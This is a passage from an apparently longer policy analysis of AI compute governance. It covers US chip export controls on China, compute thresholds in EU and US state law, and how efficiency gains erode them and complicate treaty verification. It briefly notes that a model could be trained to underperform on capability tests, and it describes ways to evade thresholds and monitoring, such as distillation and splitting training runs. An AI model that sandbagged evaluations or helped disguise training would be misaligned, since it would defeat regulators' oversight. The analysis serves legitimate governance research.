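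Defenders of the controls argue mainly from scale. Feith points out that laboratories need large amounts of computing power to train bigger models, run more experiments and put the results to use. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS support this argument when they explain that American chips are smuggled because they are faster, easier to obtain in quantity and come with more mature software. Expansión reports that only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

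Critics can answer that a laboratory needs less hardware to find an efficient method than to train a flagship model. Barnett inferred from this that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress. This is a good reason to doubt that the controls will stop Chinese research, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that they limit how many people and companies can use the results.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how AI develops. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a disagreement over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think the first country to fully automate this work could gain a decisive lead. They also argue that the United States can reasonably slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang and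 others expect a more gradual change, in which a few months would matter less.

Because of the access effect described by Pilz, Heim and Brown, defenders of export controls can promise only that the controls will delay a dangerous capability in China. The delay gives other governments time to prepare defences, and its value depends on how well they use that time.

Rhodium Group also estimates how the policy might affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms. In its first scenario, Chinese companies can rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

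| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth of Chinese chip production | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

The 7× for 2027 is well below IFP's 16× for the present, so the two sources evidently count hardware differently. Strict enforcement gives the larger ratio in every column of the table. It loses its advantage in 2030 only if the policy itself changes how fast Chinese production grows. If production grows slowly under the lenient policy and fast under the strict one, the ratio is 5× in both cases, and the United States would have given up the revenue for a lead that lasts a few years.

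Huang's argument therefore holds only if the controls encourage Chinese chipmakers enough to turn slow growth into fast growth. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks tighter controls could speed up domestic development, but says it "is going to take a while". China already had strong reasons to build its own chips, and shortages of chipmaking tools and memory limit its factories more than a lack of customers does. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. So slow growth is more likely for the next few years, as long as the controls on tools and memory hold. Forecasts for 2030 are much less certain.

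Congress may tighten the controls further. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills, including the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had introduced technology to track where its chips are.

### What the rule will test

The November rule takes away rented chips, but Chinese developers keep their engineers, methods and domestic chips. If these can easily replace the rented chips, the gap between Chinese and American models should stay about the same. Otherwise, the gap should widen, and the developers will probably limit use of their models more often.

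ChinaTalk has made a checkable forecast of how much the rule will delay China's large clusters, those with more than 2,000 chips, in reaching a given total of computing power. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month to the delay at the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of the rented computing power. The delay in model capability would probably be shorter, since later developers can learn from earlier ones.

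The results will take time to appear because existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence. A laboratory that loses its chips then may already have finished training its next model. Models released in early 2027 will mostly reflect the chip supply before the deadline, and the large companies' stockpiles could delay the effect further.

China's lag could also grow because American laboratories have strengthened their defences against distillation. Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be more informative, because the defences affect all of them, while the loss of rented chips affects some much more than others. If companies that rented heavily fell behind those that trained mostly on their own hardware, the rule would be the more likely cause. But the companies don't publish how much they rented, and those with the most overseas capacity are often also the richest.

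An unchanged lag would be ambiguous too, since it could mean that Chinese developers had found substitutes or that BIS hadn't enforced the rule. BIS will decide licence applications case by case and hasn't stated its criteria. Data on whether Chinese tenants stay at their overseas sites would help to distinguish the two explanations. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If the tenants leave and their models still keep pace, that will be strong evidence for substitution. If they are still there in 2028, the rule will have provided little evidence about substitution.

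## How efficiency gains erode compute thresholds

Export controls restrict the chips a developer can get, while a compute threshold gives the developer extra legal duties if training a model took more than a certain number of operations. Better algorithms weaken such a rule even when everyone obeys it, because a model below the threshold can eventually do what used to require a model above it.

### Thresholds in current law

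Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (quoted in Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

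California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, had the same threshold in its original version (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). The amended law still defines a frontier model by its training compute (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), but it classes a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as in California (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

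The EU and California compute thresholds cover more than pre-training. A recital of the EU act includes compute used for synthetic data generation and for fine-tuning before release. California's law also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Their 2024 proposal would miss a growing share of the compute if laboratories shifted more of it to later stages.

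Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but the additional compute for attention and post-training probably put it over. V4.1-Flash's pre-training took less than half as much. Both models are far below the American thresholds, although DeepSeek says V4-Pro is only months behind the best models.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. This costs about $140 million on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour. The table shows the effect of three years of algorithmic progress at two of the published rates, with hardware also becoming 1.3 times cheaper each year.

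| | Today | After three years at 3× a year | After three years at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the capability (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Cost of the capability | $140 million | $2.4 million | $64,000 |
| Cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | $140 million | $64 million | $64 million |
| Compute that would match a 10²⁶ FLOP run using today's methods (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |

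If efficiency improves 3× a year, the training compute needed for the capability falls below the EU threshold after about two years, or after one year at 10×. Which rate applies depends on the purpose of the law. If regulators worry about a dangerous capability that already exists, the relevant rate is the rate of catch-up progress, which most estimates put well above 3×. The threshold would erode more slowly if many of the new methods worked only in very large training runs.

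Cheaper hardware doesn't change what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can do, but it lets more developers train one. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models, while also missing more and more that are as capable as those it was meant to cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, with the number rising faster each year. The revenue test in California and New York exempts smaller companies that cross the threshold from some of the duties, but it doesn't extend coverage to capable models below the threshold.

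An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill. On the assumptions in the table, the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would have fallen below $100 million within about 16 months, and the bill would no longer have covered such a run.

### Objections to fixed thresholds

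In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She points out that neither the EU nor the US government justified the number it chose, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

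Her main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes such results to better data and improved training. However, these examples compare parameter counts, while the laws' thresholds are set in operations. A small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a larger one, so the comparison probably overstates how much the link between compute and performance has weakened.

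These thresholds also omit inference compute, the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of 2.8 orders of magnitude. That performance is equivalent to exceeding both thresholds, but the model would legally fall below them because only its training compute counts.

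Ord also writes that many techniques eventually stop benefiting from more inference compute, although OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest for tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. When each task uses 10,000 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a ten-thousandth as many tasks, so a developer with few chips could use the method for a handful of important problems but not for a popular service.

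A law that counted inference compute would have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself. Ord instead considers covering both models above 10²⁶ FLOP and models above perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP that were trained to make heavy use of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

Developers can also use distillation to keep a model below a compute threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model that stays below. California's law would still cover the company, because anyone who has trained a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. In the EU, the compute used to generate the teacher's answers should count towards the student's total, but it is less clear whether the compute used to train the teacher does. If the teacher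 belongs to another company, its training compute probably doesn't count.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. They defend it as a first filter for picking out the few models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests should then determine what safety measures a model needs. They compare this filter with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, whether or not a platform is harmful.

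Compute is a suitable basis for regulatory thresholds because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. Capability tests are also easier to manipulate, since a company can choose favourable tests or train its model to underperform. Effective compute would account for better algorithms, but regulators would first have to agree on a baseline and a measure of performance. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

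The EU act partly follows this design. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as risky because of its capabilities or number of users. In California, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Missing a dangerous model is therefore a more serious problem there, because the law has no second way to cover it.

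Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the time of GPT-4, defends thresholds because the leading language models have consistently been trained with the most compute. This pattern is less reliable when developers differ in efficiency as much as those of GPT-5 and Grok 4. A threshold can still cover the leading models despite such differences if it is set far enough below them. Newcomers with efficient methods and developers who copy older capabilities are more likely to fall below it.

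### Which way to move the number

Regulators can update a threshold, but they have reasons both to lower it and to raise it. To keep covering the same capability, they would have to lower it as fast as algorithms improve. In the example above, with algorithms improving 3× a year, the threshold would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years and would apply to many start-ups and perhaps universities. But regulators would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of regulated developers manageable. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exempt V4-Pro.

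Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Heim and Koessler mention setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute. If the largest training runs kept growing about 4.1× a year, that threshold would rise 69-fold in three years, while the compute needed for a given capability fell 27-fold. A moving threshold keeps the focus on the newest and least understood models. It stops covering older capabilities as they spread, so it makes sense only if society has learned to cope with them by then.

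Who can change the threshold also differs between jurisdictions. Article 51(3) of the EU act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips don't make a given amount of compute more dangerous. In California, SB 1047 would have let a state body set the figure from 2027. Lawmakers removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, so changing that bill's figure would probably require a new law.

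### Verifying an international limit

A treaty cap on training compute would erode in the same way, and members would also have to detect cheating by other governments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that progress in hardware and software will weaken many controls on compute over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the consequences for inspectors. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

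By one estimate, 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and the computation that chips perform per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need less power each year, making it harder to find.

| | Today | After three years at 3× a year | After three years at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s needed for the same capability | 100,000 | 3,700 | 100 |
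| Power with H100s | 120 MW | 4.4 MW | 0.12 MW |
| Power with the newer chips | 120 MW | 1.1 MW | 0.03 MW |

The last figure is about what 27 homes consume. Progress might not continue that far, because very small models may never match much larger ones. But even the run in the middle column would fit in an ordinary data centre.

Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could focus on the largest owners of compute if they cared only about the most capable current models. That wouldn't be enough under a treaty that stops development at a certain level, because the leading models would stop advancing while the amount of hardware needed to reach the forbidden level kept falling. To prevent that fall, the treaty would also have to restrict research, and Barnett's figures suggest that a great deal of algorithmic research needs little compute.

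Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the ability to halt advanced AI development worldwide. Their MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists the trend in compute requirements and the amount of compute to monitor after a halt among its open questions. Scher and Thiergart also decline to give a number, but they expect inspectors will need to monitor much more than the world's 50 largest data centres.

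### Runs spread over many sites

Low-communication training also makes compute thresholds harder to enforce, because a run no longer needs a single large site. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 data centres. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to break a treaty could afford it. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, enough to run 5,000 H100s, and most of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI.

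Dividing a training run among several providers doesn't reduce its total compute, so a legal threshold still applies, but each provider sees only part of the run. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a customer could disguise a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when they divide a run among several providers.

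Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips from the factory on. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there, then use devices on the chips or cameras to check that they stay where their owners declared them. This works less well for chips that governments never registered, and it would fail if developers learned to train on large numbers of gaming chips.

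They also suggest allowing fast links only within small groups of chips, for example 128 at a time. Slow connections outside each group would carry text for users but not the much larger exchanges of ordinary training. Algorithmic progress weakens this limit because low-communication methods need less traffic between groups and a single group can do more by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s take 2.3 years to perform 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP but only 23 days to perform 10²³.

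Some of the proposed hardware may arrive too late. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, are the least developed. He expects them to take six to eight years or more to build and deploy widely. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take only 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in six years, so the meters would have to enforce a far lower limit than the one that prompted their design. More countries may also learn to make advanced chips by then, in which case the few states that now control production would lose the power to require such meters.

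Lower limits also bring more people under surveillance. Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to cover small dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Inspectors might also have to enter military sites, which governments would resist. Scher and Thiergart recommend adding whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to the technical checks, because these can expose a secret project even when it uses too few chips to show up in power records.
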